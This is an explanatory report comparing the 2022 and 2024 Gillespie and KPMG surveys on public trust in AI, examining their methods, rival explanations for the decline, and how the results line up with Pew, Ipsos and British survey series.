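# Change in public trust in AI between 2022 and 2024 in the Gillespie and KPMG surveys

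## The two surveys and how they were compared

*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) compares a new survey with one that the same team ran two years earlier. Between late 2022 and around the start of 2025, the share of people in 17 countries who were willing to rely on AI systems fell from 52% to 43%. The share who saw those systems as trustworthy fell from 63% to 56%, and the share who felt worried about them rose from 49% to 62%. Reported use of AI at work grew over the same period.

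### Who ran the surveys, and when

Nicole Gillespie and Steve Lockey worked on both surveys. They ran the first from the University of Queensland in September and October 2022 and published the results in 2023. They ran the second from the University of Melbourne between November 2024 and mid-January 2025 and published the results that April. The first survey closed about a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and the second opened about two years after the release. ChatGPT brought generative AI (AI that produces text, images, audio or video on request) to a mass public.

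KPMG, the accounting and consulting firm, helped pay for both surveys. In *Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Gillespie, Curtis and colleagues acknowledge an Australian government research grant and a KPMG grant for the 2022 survey. KPMG International, KPMG Australia and the University of Melbourne funded the 2024 survey. The university team reports that it led the design, conduct, analysis and reporting of both surveys, and that it worked independently on the 2024 survey. However, the advisory group for the 2024 survey included KPMG International's global head of AI and the leader of its "trusted AI" practice. KPMG's involvement gives it an interest in how readers interpret the results, though it is hard to see how that would produce a fall in trust between two rounds of the same questions.

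### What the researchers mean by trust

Gillespie and colleagues define trust as "a willingness to be vulnerable to an AI system", based on positive expectations of how the system will operate. Someone who acts on a system's recommendation, or hands over personal data to it, accepts the chance of being let down. The researchers measure this willingness on a 7-point scale from "completely unwilling" to "completely willing", and they distinguish two forms of it:

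- **Willingness to rely** concerns a system's output. One question asks how willing people are to rely on information or content that an AI system provides.
- **Willingness to share information** concerns personal data. One question asks how willing people are to share relevant information about themselves so that a system can perform a task for them.

The trust scale also includes a direct question on how willing people are to "trust AI systems".

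Perceived trustworthiness is a belief about the system. Respondents rate how far they agree, again on a 7-point scale, that most AI applications "produce output that is accurate" or "are safe and secure to use". Perceived trustworthiness correlates strongly with willingness to trust (.79 in the 2024 survey) but usually scores higher, which the researchers attribute to the absence of risk in holding an opinion. Across all 47 countries in 2024, 58% of respondents saw AI systems as trustworthy and 46% were willing to trust them.

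Willingness to share information is also higher than willingness to rely on AI. For healthcare AI in 2024, 57% were willing to share information and 48% were willing to rely on it. This difference matters because the finding that trust fell is based on willingness to rely and perceived trustworthiness. The published table of changes since 2022 has no column for willingness to share information or for the full trust scale.

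Worry is a separate, 5-point measure. The 62% who count as worried are those who felt moderately, very or extremely worried.

### Samples and their limits

Both surveys drew on online panels, which are pools of people who have signed up to answer questionnaires. Dynata, a commercial supplier, provided the panels for the 2024 survey. The researchers aimed for about 1,000 adults in each country, matched to official statistics on age, gender and region, and removed people who answered too fast or failed attention checks. They report the same methodology and standard of representativeness for 2022.

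People over 65 were underrepresented in some of the 2024 samples. They made up 10% of the Chinese sample instead of the expected 17%, and 11% of the Israeli sample instead of 18%. Panels in emerging economies also tend to overrepresent graduates, and 87% of the Indian respondents had a university degree. If such a bias was about equally strong in both surveys, it distorts the estimated level of trust in a country more than the estimated change. Gillespie and colleagues checked that age and education did not explain differences between countries, but their method notes contain no equivalent check for change over time.

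The surveys questioned different people each time, a design called a repeated cross-section. This design can show that a population became less willing to rely on AI, but not how any individual's view changed. A net fall of nine percentage points could mean that nine people in a hundred changed their minds, or that twenty lost confidence while eleven gained it. The design also cannot establish whether the people who started using AI after 2022 were the ones who lost trust in it. Gillespie and colleagues therefore describe their results as general trends. Two rounds are also too few to show when trust changed. It may have fallen steadily, dropped at once in 2023, or risen before it fell.

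### Matching the two surveys

The 2024 survey covered more countries and asked about a different set of technologies, so the researchers had to limit both datasets to the countries and technologies that both surveys covered.

The first step was to keep only the 17 countries in both surveys: Australia, Brazil, Canada, China, Estonia, Finland, France, Germany, India, Israel, Japan, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Africa, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each country has about the same number of respondents, so Estonia counts about as much as India in the overall figures.

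Each respondent answered most questions about one AI use case, assigned at random. The 2022 survey had five use cases and the 2024 survey had four, with three in common: AI in general; healthcare AI, which doctors use to inform diagnosis and treatment; and human resources AI, which managers use to inform hiring and promotion. The comparison uses only the answers about these three. It leaves out all 2024 answers about generative AI, because it was not one of the 2022 survey's use cases.

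Keeping only three use cases from each survey shrinks the samples. The 2022 survey had five use cases, so roughly 600 people per country remain if it divided its respondents evenly among them. The 2024 survey had four, which leaves roughly 750 per country. Both figures are this report's estimates from the published totals, and they imply overall samples of about 10,000 people in 2022 and 13,000 in 2024.

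Finally, because the researchers had added, dropped or reworded some questions, they recalculated each combined score from the items that were the same or "substantively similar" in both surveys, and compared the results.

| | 2022 survey | 2024 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Fieldwork | September–October 2022 | November 2024 to mid-January 2025 |
| Respondents | 17,193 in 17 countries | 48,340 in 47 countries |
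| Use cases | Five, including the three shared ones | The three shared ones and generative AI |
| Trust scale | 8 items | 7 items |
| Trustworthiness scale | 14 items | 9 items |
| People per country in the comparison (derived) | About 600 | About 750 |

With samples of this size, a difference between the two years has a 95% margin of error of a little over one percentage point across all 17 countries and about five points within a single country. These figures treat the samples as simple random samples, which panels are not. The researchers marked a change as significant only if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than once in a thousand times. For a percentage in one country, that requires a shift of about nine points, although tests on average scores can detect smaller ones.

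The researchers applied a looser standard to change over time than to differences between groups in the same year. They reported a difference between countries or age groups only if it accounted for at least 3% of the variation in answers. They reported any statistically significant change since 2022, reasoning that small shifts in a whole population can still be informative. A rough calculation from the percentages suggests that the fall in willingness to rely on AI accounts for just under 1% of the variation in answers, so answers differed far more among people in the same year than between the two years.

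### What else changed in the questionnaire

Shortening a scale can change its average even if nobody changes their mind. In the 2024 survey, 65% of people across the 47 countries believed AI systems had technical ability, but only 52% saw them as safe and ethical to use. A trustworthiness scale that loses more safety questions than ability questions will therefore show a higher score. Recalculating on shared items removes most of this problem. Some risk remains because "substantively similar" items may differ in wording, and the method notes do not list which items the researchers kept. People may also answer a question differently when it appears with eight others instead of thirteen.

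The change in how the surveys described AI is harder to correct for. Before the questions on trust, respondents in both years read a short definition adapted from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The researchers rewrote it for 2024 to cover generating content. The new version lists "predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions" as the outputs of AI, and its examples begin with systems that generate text, images and videos. So although the comparison leaves out the generative AI use case, every 2024 respondent read about generative AI before answering the questions on trust.

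The new definition could have raised trust by bringing to mind a useful chatbot, or lowered it by bringing to mind a fabricated image. It probably mattered most to people asked about AI in general, since those asked about healthcare or human resources AI then read a specific description of that system. If the definition had caused much of the fall in trust, the fall should be steeper for AI in general than for the other two. Readers cannot check this because the published comparison pools all three. In 2024, 44% were willing to trust generative AI and 45% were willing to trust AI in general, which suggests a modest effect. However, both groups had read the same definition, so this is weak evidence about how people would have answered with the old one.

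The definition of AI cannot have affected how much people said they knew about AI, at least in 2024, because the questions about that came before the definition. The researchers also changed their questions about AI use at work, which affects the comparison of adoption but not of trust.

### Why the headline figures seem to show a rise

The two reports appear to show the opposite result. The share of people willing to trust AI was 39% in the report published in 2023 and 46% in the one published in 2025. However, the two figures are based on different countries, use cases, questions and, very probably, scoring.

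The change in countries explains little of the difference. The 2025 report added many emerging economies, where trust is higher, but averaging its own national figures over the original 17 countries still gives about 45%, because that group already included India (76%) and China (68%). The new generative AI use case explains even less, since the 47-country figure would still be about 46% without it.

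The share of people who were ambivalent about trusting AI fell from 32% in the 2023 report to 19% in the 2025 report. The unwilling share rose from about 29% to 35%. The 29% is derived from the earlier report, in which Gillespie and colleagues gave 61% as ambivalent or unwilling. The willing share also rose, almost in proportion, so that 57% of people who were not ambivalent were willing to trust AI in each report.

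A change in scoring would produce this pattern. The 2025 report labels people as ambivalent if they were "neither willing nor unwilling", the midpoint of the scale. But a person's trust score combines seven answers and will often fall between two points, such as at 3.7 or 4.3. Classifying these scores requires cut-offs around the midpoint, which the method notes to the 2025 report don't give. If the 2023 report used a wider middle band, it would have classified some people as ambivalent whom the 2025 report would have classified as mildly willing or unwilling.

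Some of the shrinkage could be real, as people with more experience of AI formed an opinion. The 2022 data suggest that this is not the main explanation. The 2023 report found 39% willing to trust AI, but the recalculated figure for willingness to rely on it is 52%, from the same survey. Reliance is usually the lower of the two forms of trust, so the choice of questions should have narrowed that gap. Dropping two use cases could explain the gap only if about 20% of people had been willing to trust AI in those two, and no use case in the 2024 survey scored below 42%.

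The matched figures avoid this problem because the researchers processed both years together. The average score for willingness to rely on AI also fell, from 4.3 to 4.0 on the 7-point scale, and averages do not depend on which responses are counted as ambivalent.

The ambivalent group causes confusion even within a single year. Melbourne Business School's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* (2025), the university's own announcement, reports that more than half of people globally are "unwilling to trust AI". That figure, 54%, combines the 35% who were unwilling with the 19% who were neither willing nor unwilling.

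## Why trust fell: the authors' explanation and its rivals

Gillespie and colleagues say trust likely fell because people gained experience with AI. Generative AI let ordinary people use the technology directly, and they learned where it failed as well as what it did well. The researchers give the example of hallucination, in which a system presents a fluent but false statement as fact. On this account, the 2022 answers were partly due to hype, while the 2024 answers reflect "a more considered reliance on these tools". This is the researchers' interpretation, which the survey did not test.

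There are good reasons to accept this explanation. Someone who has never used an AI system may assume that a computer gets its facts right, and a single invented reference can end that assumption. The same person may keep using the system because it saves time, so use can rise while trust falls. In the 2024 survey, among people with experience of the AI in question, more than three-quarters reported experiencing or observing improved efficiency, and 54% reported inaccurate outcomes. If people now rely on AI less where it is unreliable, the fall in trust reflects better judgement.

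In the announcement from Melbourne Business School, Gillespie describes a wider tension between the benefits people get from AI and its harms, which in the survey include job loss and less human contact. This mixed experience would lower trust only if people had expected better, so the explanation depends on people having had inflated expectations in 2022, when few had used generative AI.

The claim that reliance has become more considered is harder to defend. In the 2024 survey, 66% of employees who used AI said they had relied on its output without evaluating it, and 56% said they had made mistakes in their work because of AI. No matching figure exists for 2022, so careless use may have been even more common among the smaller number of users then. Still, people can say they are less willing to rely on AI and keep relying on it because it is convenient.

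### Does using AI lower trust in it?

Gillespie and colleagues found that people who use AI more often tend to trust it more, whereas one might expect the reverse if experience of AI lowers trust. Trust and frequency of use correlate at .48 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one) across the 47 countries. People with some AI training were also almost twice as likely to trust AI as people without it.

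The obvious reply is that trust leads people to take up AI and keep using it, so users can remain the more trusting group even if each of them trusts it less than before. New users may also differ from early ones. Suppose that 40 of 100 people use AI and 30 of them trust it, while 20 of the 60 non-users trust it. Then 30 of the non-users start using it, 12 of whom trust it, and nobody changes their mind. Trust falls from 75% to 60% among users and from 33% to 27% among the remaining non-users, while overall trust stays at 50%.

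The example only partly helps the authors' explanation. It shows why comparing users with non-users in a single year cannot refute that explanation. But it also shows that an influx of sceptical users cannot lower trust across a whole population, even if it lowers the average among users, so some people must have come to answer differently.

Several writers expect experience with AI to increase trust. *New sources of inaccuracy*, in Harvard's *Misinformation Review*, argues that the authoritative style of hallucinated answers may invite trust or shallow reading. Errors that users don't notice give them no reason to trust AI less. Tech Policy Press' *AI trustwashing changes how consumers judge credibility* describes a "trust trap", in which people get used to quick, confident answers and gradually stop questioning them. *Trust and Trustworthiness in Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Carson,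 Luong and Seifert, 2026) also assumes that interacting with generative AI feels safe but remains risky. These are arguments about how people might respond, and none of them measures the change in trust between 2022 and 2024. They do show that exposure could raise or lower trust, depending on how often people catch the errors.

The team's own earlier data also count against a simple link between familiarity and distrust. Its 2023 report found that trust in AI and awareness of it both rose between 2020 and 2022 in five Western countries (Australia, Canada, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States). Awareness may have affected trust differently before ChatGPT, when it mostly meant knowing that AI worked in the background of familiar products, whereas a chatbot makes its mistakes in front of the user. That distinction is reasonable, but it limits the explanation to generative AI.

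The comparison between 2022 and 2024 leaves out the answers about generative AI, and few people had direct experience of the specialised systems it does include. In the 2024 survey, 18% of those asked about healthcare AI and 21% of those asked about human resources AI reported any. The authors' explanation therefore works only if experience with generative AI also lowers trust in specialised systems. For example, someone who catches a chatbot inventing a fact would have to become warier of software that helps to diagnose cancer.

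Disappointment with one use of AI could plausibly spill over to others, especially among people who think of AI as one thing, but this is an extra assumption. *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?* (2025), a study of university students, treats the type of task as one influence on trust. If trust depends on the task even within a single chatbot, disappointment with one use need not reduce trust in AI used in a hospital.

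### Public debate and changed questions

People can also become warier of AI without using it. Between the two surveys, AI was constantly in the news and in political debate, often because of job losses, deepfakes and catastrophic risk. Someone who followed that debate might have been more cautious about AI in hospitals in 2024 than in 2022, even with no more experience of it. This would explain the fall in trust in AI for healthcare and hiring more directly than a spillover from people's experience with chatbots.

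Information Age's *Aussies more scared than excited about AI* quotes a commentator, Wright, who holds a similar view. Wright attributes Australians' mistrust to "fear and confusion", made worse by privacy concerns and "very loud doomsday headlines". This explains the level of mistrust in one country, not a change since 2022, and Wright offers no measure of how much news people saw. The proposed remedy is education. But self-reported knowledge of AI was the same on average in both surveys, so growing confusion is an unlikely cause of the fall, unless people were confused without realising it.

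The part of Wright's explanation about fear fits the data better, since worry rose sharply while trust fell. But bad experiences could just as well have caused the worry, and the two surveys cannot show where it came from.

Part of the fall may also come from changes to the questionnaire, especially the rewritten definition of AI, though no one appears to have proposed this as the main cause. This effect is hard to separate from the authors' explanation, a spillover from chatbots, because both should lower trust most for AI in general. Separate results for the three use cases would therefore be of limited help in telling them apart. If trust in healthcare AI fell as steeply as trust in AI in general, that would be evidence against both explanations and for a broader change of mood.

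A more useful test would divide respondents by whether they use AI. If experience with AI alone explains the fall in trust, people who did not use AI in 2024 should be as trusting as similar people were in 2022. The comparison must be with similar people because the non-users most willing to use AI in 2022 will have become users by 2024. Both surveys asked employees about their use of AI, so the researchers could attempt this test for employees, although they changed the wording of those questions.

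### Safeguards and the model of trust

Another explanation is that people found more to worry about in AI while the rules governing it did not change. Gillespie holds a version of this view, as well as the explanation based on experience. BFM's *Building Trust in the Age of AI at Work* (2025), a radio interview with her, discusses why adoption is outpacing governance. In the university's announcement, she also describes a "growing need for reassurance" that organisations are using AI safely and responsibly.

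The best evidence for this is that assurance mechanisms came to matter more. These are steps an organisation takes to show that it uses AI responsibly, such as accuracy monitoring, human oversight or independent review. The share of people who said they would be more willing to trust an AI system if such mechanisms were in place rose from 72% in 2022 to 80% in 2024. Gillespie and colleagues report an increase in all 17 countries, but their table shows a fall in Brazil, from 5.9 to 5.6 on a 7-point scale. The overall rise may also be smaller than published, because the country scores in the table average 5.3 for 2022, not the published 5.0, and 5.6 for 2024. KPMG has a commercial interest in this finding, since it sells help with AI assurance. Its global head of AI, David Rowlands, used the announcement to promote the firm's "Trusted AI approach".

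However, the perceived adequacy of safeguards did not fall overall, averaging 4.0 in both years. The question was whether current rules are enough to make AI use safe, so greater danger under the same rules should have lowered the score. The score may have held steady because most people don't know which laws apply to AI and so have no firm view to revise. But then it is hard to see how the state of those laws could have lowered their trust.

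Much of the safeguards explanation's appeal comes from a statistical model in the 2025 report. Gillespie and colleagues used structural equation modelling, which combines related questions into underlying factors and estimates the links between those factors simultaneously. Their model predicts trust from four "drivers". Each driver's standardized weight is the difference in trust, in standard deviations, associated with a one-standard-deviation difference in that driver when the others are equal.

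| Driver | Weight | Average change from 2022 to 2024 (derived) |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions: adequate safeguards, and confidence in the organisations that develop and use AI | .62 | Safeguards −0.08 on a 7-point scale; confidence not published |
| Expected benefits | .23 | Not published |
| Knowledge: understanding, ability to use AI, and training | .11 | Self-reported knowledge +0.05 on a 5-point scale |
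| Perceived risks | −.08 | +0.18 on a 5-point scale |

The model accounts for 79% of the variation in trust between people in the 2024 survey, but for much less of the fall. The changes in the table are averages of the published country scores, and converting them to standard deviations requires an assumption about how much answers vary. If the standard deviation is 1.5 points on the 7-point scales and 1 point on the 5-point scales, multiplying the changes by their weights predicts a fall in trust of about 0.04 standard deviations, even if safeguards receive the full institutional weight. The observed fall in willingness to rely was 0.31 points, or about 0.21 standard deviations, so the measured drivers predict about a fifth of it.

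The two unpublished changes, in the institutional driver and in expected benefits, could make up the difference. A fall of about a quarter of a standard deviation in the institutional driver would be enough, and a drop in confidence in technology companies and governments might account for it. Expected benefits alone would have to fall by about 0.7 standard deviations, which is a large change for two years. People did become less likely to think that the benefits of AI outweigh its risks, but their answers do not show how much of that change came from lower expected benefits.

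A more basic problem with using the model to explain change is that it describes how trusting and distrusting people differed at one time. People who are generally positive about AI tend to expect benefits, have confidence in technology companies and trust the systems, whether or not any of these attitudes causes the others. The model also pools all 47 countries, so differences between countries such as Nigeria and Finland contribute to the weights. The researchers warn that causality "cannot and should not be inferred" from these data, although they describe the drivers as influencing trust.

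Similar relationships appeared in the 2022 survey. That makes the pattern more credible as a description of who trusts AI, but it does not explain why overall trust fell. If each driver was as strongly related to trust in both years, and the drivers themselves hardly changed, then people with the same views about laws and risks trusted AI less in 2024 than in 2022. Learning from hallucinations that AI can be unreliable would have that effect, and so would a change in how people understood the questions.

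### What the differences between countries show

Trust fell much more in some countries than in others, which allows a rough test of all these explanations. If growing use of AI lowered trust, trust should have fallen most where use grew most. Japan and South Korea fit that prediction poorly. In Japan, the average willingness to rely on AI fell by 0.7 points, more than anywhere else, while the share of employees using AI at work rose by only two percentage points. In South Korea, that share rose by 16 percentage points, but willingness to rely on AI did not change.

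Gillespie and colleagues published average scores for all 17 countries, so the same comparison can be made across all of them. The correlation between the change in willingness to rely on AI from 2022 to 2024 and the change in employee use is about .01, which means there was almost no linear relationship between the two. The table gives the correlations for the other measures, with and without South Korea.

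| Change since 2022 in | Correlation with change in willingness to rely | Without South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Employee use of AI | .01 | −.03 |
| Worry | .05 | .12 |
| Perceived risks | −.29 | −.19 |
| Perceived adequacy of safeguards | .30 | .06 |
| View that benefits outweigh risks | .29 | .13 |

Neither the growth in employee use nor the rise in worry is related to the fall in trust. The other three correlations are in the expected direction, with trust holding up somewhat better where people's views of safeguards, risks and benefits also held up better. This gives the safeguards explanation slightly more support than the one the authors prefer.

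But 17 rounded data points cannot settle the matter. A correlation of .30 from so few countries has a 95% confidence interval from about −.2 to .7, and the interval for employee use runs from about −.5 to .5. Single countries also affect the results heavily. The safeguards correlation almost disappears without South Korea, where the safeguards score rose from 3.4 to 4.0, and rises to .50 without Japan.

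Employee use is also an imperfect measure of exposure. It leaves out personal use and people without jobs, and it had little room to grow in China and India, where 89% of employees already used AI in 2022. Even with an accurate measure, national averages can hide an effect of exposure on individuals' trust.

Separating these explanations requires data on individuals. A panel study, which interviews the same people repeatedly, could show whether trust falls after people start using AI or had already fallen among people who never used it. An experiment could give a randomly chosen group regular use of a chatbot, then ask everyone about both chatbots and healthcare AI. If the chatbot users were less willing than the others to rely on a diagnostic system, that would be direct evidence of the spillover that the authors' explanation depends on.

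## Whether other repeated surveys show the same change

Other surveys also show that people became more worried about AI after 2022, and in the annual ones, most of the rise came in the first months after ChatGPT's release. Their evidence on trust is weaker and more mixed. None of their trend questions covers how willing people are to rely on an AI system's output, the measure that fell from 52% to 43% in the 17 countries.

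### When worry rose

The clearest record comes from the United States, where Pew Research Center (2026) has asked adults every year since December 2022 whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. Pew, a non-partisan research organisation, puts the question to members of a panel it recruits at random. In 2026, 3,488 people answered, giving a margin of error of 1.8 percentage points.

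| Wave | More concerned | Equally both | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

The share who were more concerned rose by 14 points in under eight months and then stopped rising. If it had risen steadily from December 2022 to August 2024, it would have been about 43% in the 2023 wave. Pew also asked a version of the question in November 2021, when 37% were more concerned. That version described AI as computer programs that learn human tasks, so the comparison is inexact, but it suggests that little changed in the year before ChatGPT.

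Pew's question measures the balance between concern and excitement, so a person can become "more concerned than excited" by losing enthusiasm, without worrying more. Ipsos, a market research company, measures worry more directly by asking people whether they agree that "products and services using artificial intelligence make me nervous". In Ipsos' *Global Opinions and Expectations about Artificial Intelligence* (2022), an average of 39% agreed across 28 countries. The interviews took place between 19 November and 3 December 2021, a year before ChatGPT was released, according to the World Economic Forum's *Emerging Economies More Optimistic about Artificial Intelligence, Survey Finds* (2022).

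Ipsos' *Global Views on A.I. 2023* (2023) reported that the average was 52% by early June 2023. It was 50% when Ipsos (2024) repeated the question in April and May 2024, and 53% when Ipsos (2025) did so in March and April 2025. The list of countries changed from wave to wave, so these averages are slightly unreliable as a trend. However, 13 of the 17 countries in the Gillespie surveys were in both the 2021 and 2024 Ipsos waves, and all of those except China were in all four.

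| | Nervous, 2021 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | More benefits than drawbacks, 2021 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 51% | 69% | 64% | 67% | 37% | 44% |
| Brazil | 35% | 51% | 47% | 46% | 57% | 56% |
| Canada | 49% | 63% | 63% | 64% | 32% | 40% |
| China | 30% | – | 34% | – | 78% | 83% |
| France | 32% | 52% | 49% | 50% | 31% | 41% |
| Germany | 37% | 46% | 44% | 46% | 37% | 47% |
| Great Britain | 50% | 65% | 64% | 61% | 38% | 46% |
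| India | 53% | 58% | 51% | 65% | 71% | 62% |
| Japan | 20% | 23% | 25% | 29% | 42% | 48% |
| Netherlands | 36% | 50% | 49% | 52% | 33% | 36% |
| South Africa | 52% | 53% | 54% | 47% | 57% | 62% |
| South Korea | 32% | 44% | 40% | 40% | 62% | 66% |
| United States | 52% | 63% | 64% | 64% | 35% | 39% |
| Average without China (derived) | 42% | 53% | 51% | 53% | 44% | 49% |

Nervousness rose between 2021 and 2024 in 12 of the 13 countries, all except India. Ipsos interviewed about 700 people per country on average, so a change of up to about five points in one country could be due to chance, but nine of the rises are larger than that. India's figures are the least comparable across years, because Ipsos interviewed people there entirely online in 2021 but not in 2023.

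The average for the same 12 countries jumped by 11 or 12 points and then levelled off, as in Pew's series. In the United States, Pew found concern still low in mid-December 2022, and Ipsos found nervousness already at its new level by early June 2023. If the two questions measure the same mood, most of the American jump happened within about six months of ChatGPT's release. The 13-point rise in worry in the 17-country comparison therefore probably happened mostly in early 2023, well over a year before the 2024 survey.

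Japan is a partial exception, because nervousness there has crept up in every wave, from 20% to 29%.

### Perceived benefits

Ipsos also asked whether AI products and services have "more benefits than drawbacks". In 11 of the 13 countries, more people agreed in 2024 than in 2021. But Gillespie and colleagues found that people across their 17 countries became less likely to think that the benefits of AI outweigh its risks.

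The survey dates may explain some of this conflict. The first Ipsos survey took place about ten months before the 2022 survey by Gillespie's team. If opinions of AI were still improving during 2022, as that team's earlier data suggest, Ipsos would have captured the improvement and Gillespie's team would have missed most of it. That improvement could then mask a later fall in the Ipsos figures. This would not cast doubt on when worry jumped, since Pew's figures hardly moved between late 2021 and late 2022.

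The wording also differs. "Drawbacks" of a product may suggest inconvenience or cost, while "risks" of AI may suggest job losses or loss of control. Someone who started using a chatbot in 2023 could find it more useful than expected and also become more nervous about the technology's future. Ipsos asked the same people about both statements, so the composition of its samples cannot explain why nervousness and perceived benefits rose together.

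### Trust

Ipsos has only one trust question with answers from before ChatGPT. The share of people who said they trust companies that use AI as much as other companies rose from 50% in 2021 to 52% in 2023. Across the 12 countries that took part in every wave, it rose from 43% to 47%. This is poor evidence against a fall in trust in AI, because the question asks people to compare companies that use AI with other companies. Agreement can rise because people trust other companies less, or because so many companies now use AI that the distinction has lost its meaning.

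Two questions that measure trust more directly have results only from 2023 onwards. The share who trust companies using AI to protect their personal data was 50% in 2023, 47% in 2024 and 48% in 2025. The share who trust AI not to discriminate was 56% in 2023 and 54% in both later years. In the 12 countries, where the mix of respondents is more stable, the first figure fell from 43% to 40% between 2023 and 2025, and the second from about 50% to 46%. These small falls began after the jump in worry had ended.

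The change also varied by country. Between 2023 and 2025, both measures fell by at least eight points in Brazil, Great Britain and the Netherlands. They barely moved in the United States, and South Africans became more likely to trust AI not to discriminate. In Great Britain, trust on personal data fell from 42% to 33%, while nervousness fell from 65% to 61%. Worry and trust evidently don't always move in opposite directions, which was also true of the country scores from Gillespie's team.

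The sharpest contrast in the Gillespie and KPMG surveys was between Japan, where willingness to rely on AI fell most, and South Korea, where it did not change. The Ipsos surveys do not show this contrast. From 2023 to 2024, both Ipsos measures of trust fell by five points in Japan and by three or four in South Korea, and these declines are too similar to distinguish. The contrast could have arisen before Ipsos began asking these questions in mid-2023, or it could be specific to relying on AI's output.

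### Specific uses of AI in Britain

The closest match in timing is a pair of British surveys by the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of data and AI on society, and the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. The first, reported in *How do people feel about AI?* (2023), questioned over 4,000 adults in Great Britain in November 2022. The second, reported under the same title in 2025, questioned 3,513 people across the UK between 25 October and 24 November 2024.

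Both surveys asked about named uses of AI, six of which appeared in both years. For each use, respondents separately rated how beneficial they thought it was and how concerned they were about it. Perceived benefit stayed about the same, with a slight rise for facial recognition in policing, but concern increased. The share who were concerned about using AI to assess eligibility for welfare benefits rose from 44% to 59%. The Ada Lovelace Institute reports higher concern for all six uses. NatCen carried out the second survey, and its *How does the public feel about Artificial Intelligence (AI)?* reports higher concern for five, leaving out driverless cars.

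Subtracting each person's concern from the benefit they saw gives a net score. Benefit outweighed concern for five of the six uses in the first survey, but for only three in the second. This helps reconcile the British results with the 17-country comparison. The score on a question about whether benefits outweigh risks can fall because people see more risk, even if they see as much benefit as before.

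The result for cancer scans is the most relevant because this use resembles the healthcare AI in the Gillespie surveys. Its net score fell from 1.58 to 1.34. People still viewed it positively, but they had become warier of a specialised medical system that few of them would have knowingly encountered. Answers to a general survey question might have changed by 2024 because "AI" had come to mean ChatGPT, but that is less likely when the question specifically mentions cancer scans.

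The share of people who said laws and regulations would make them more comfortable with AI also rose, from 62% to 72%. There was a similar rise in the 17 countries in the share who wanted assurance mechanisms.

The two surveys differ in ways that call for caution. The second added Northern Ireland and deliberately included more people with low incomes, few digital skills, or Black or Asian backgrounds. Weighting corrects for this, but the institute describes the changes as indicative, not conclusive. The first survey also covered 17 uses of AI and the second covered eight, two of them new, so people judged welfare assessment alongside different technologies.

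### Why the surveys differ

The rise in worry does not seem to depend much on how the surveys recruited people. The Gillespie and Ipsos surveys both used online panels, whose members may differ from the public in their attitudes to technology. Ipsos also warns that its samples in countries such as Brazil and South Africa are more urban, educated or affluent than the population. But in the United States, worry rose at the same time and by similar amounts in Pew's randomly recruited panel (14 points) and Ipsos' online panel (11 points). In Britain, the second Ada Lovelace survey also used a randomly recruited panel and, like Ipsos, found rising concern. There is no similar comparison for willingness to rely on AI.

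What people think of when they hear "AI" probably matters more. In the 2024 British survey, concern ranged from 39% for facial recognition in policing to 75% for driverless cars, and was 47% for general-purpose chatbots. A respondent asked about AI in general could be thinking of any of these. In 2021, Ipsos told people that AI meant "computers and robots" doing things that usually require human intelligence. Many people would have connected that description with a chatbot only after 2022.

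Surveys with "trust" in their headline findings may measure something other than trust in AI. The British government's annual tracker, summarised in the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Public Attitudes to Data and AI, Wave 4*, showed growing trust by 2024 in how organisations handle data. People can become more confident about data handling while becoming less willing to act on what an AI system tells them.

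### Since January 2025

The latest of these Ipsos figures on trust date from two to three months after the 2024 survey ended. They show neither a recovery nor a sharp further fall in the 12 countries from the year before. *Concern and excitement about AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) found that a median of 34% across 25 countries were more concerned than excited, with about half saying so in the United States, Australia and Brazil. These figures cover a single year, so they do not show which way opinion was moving.

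Only the American series runs into 2026. Overall concern has been flat since 2023, although more people now use AI. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), based on a February 2026 survey of 5,119 adults, found that 49% had used a chatbot, up from 33% in 2024, according to Good Faith Media's *U.S. Adults Have Mixed Views of AI, Pew Study Finds* (2026). If using AI reliably made people more worried, an increase that large should have raised concern. The new users may have been reassured about as often as they were alarmed, or people may have already made up their minds in 2023.

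Although the overall level of concern is flat, Pew Research Center reports that concern among young adults has kept climbing, so it must have held steady or fallen among older people. The share of Americans who thought AI would lead to fewer jobs in the country over the next 20 years also rose, from 64% in August 2024 to 71% by June 2026.
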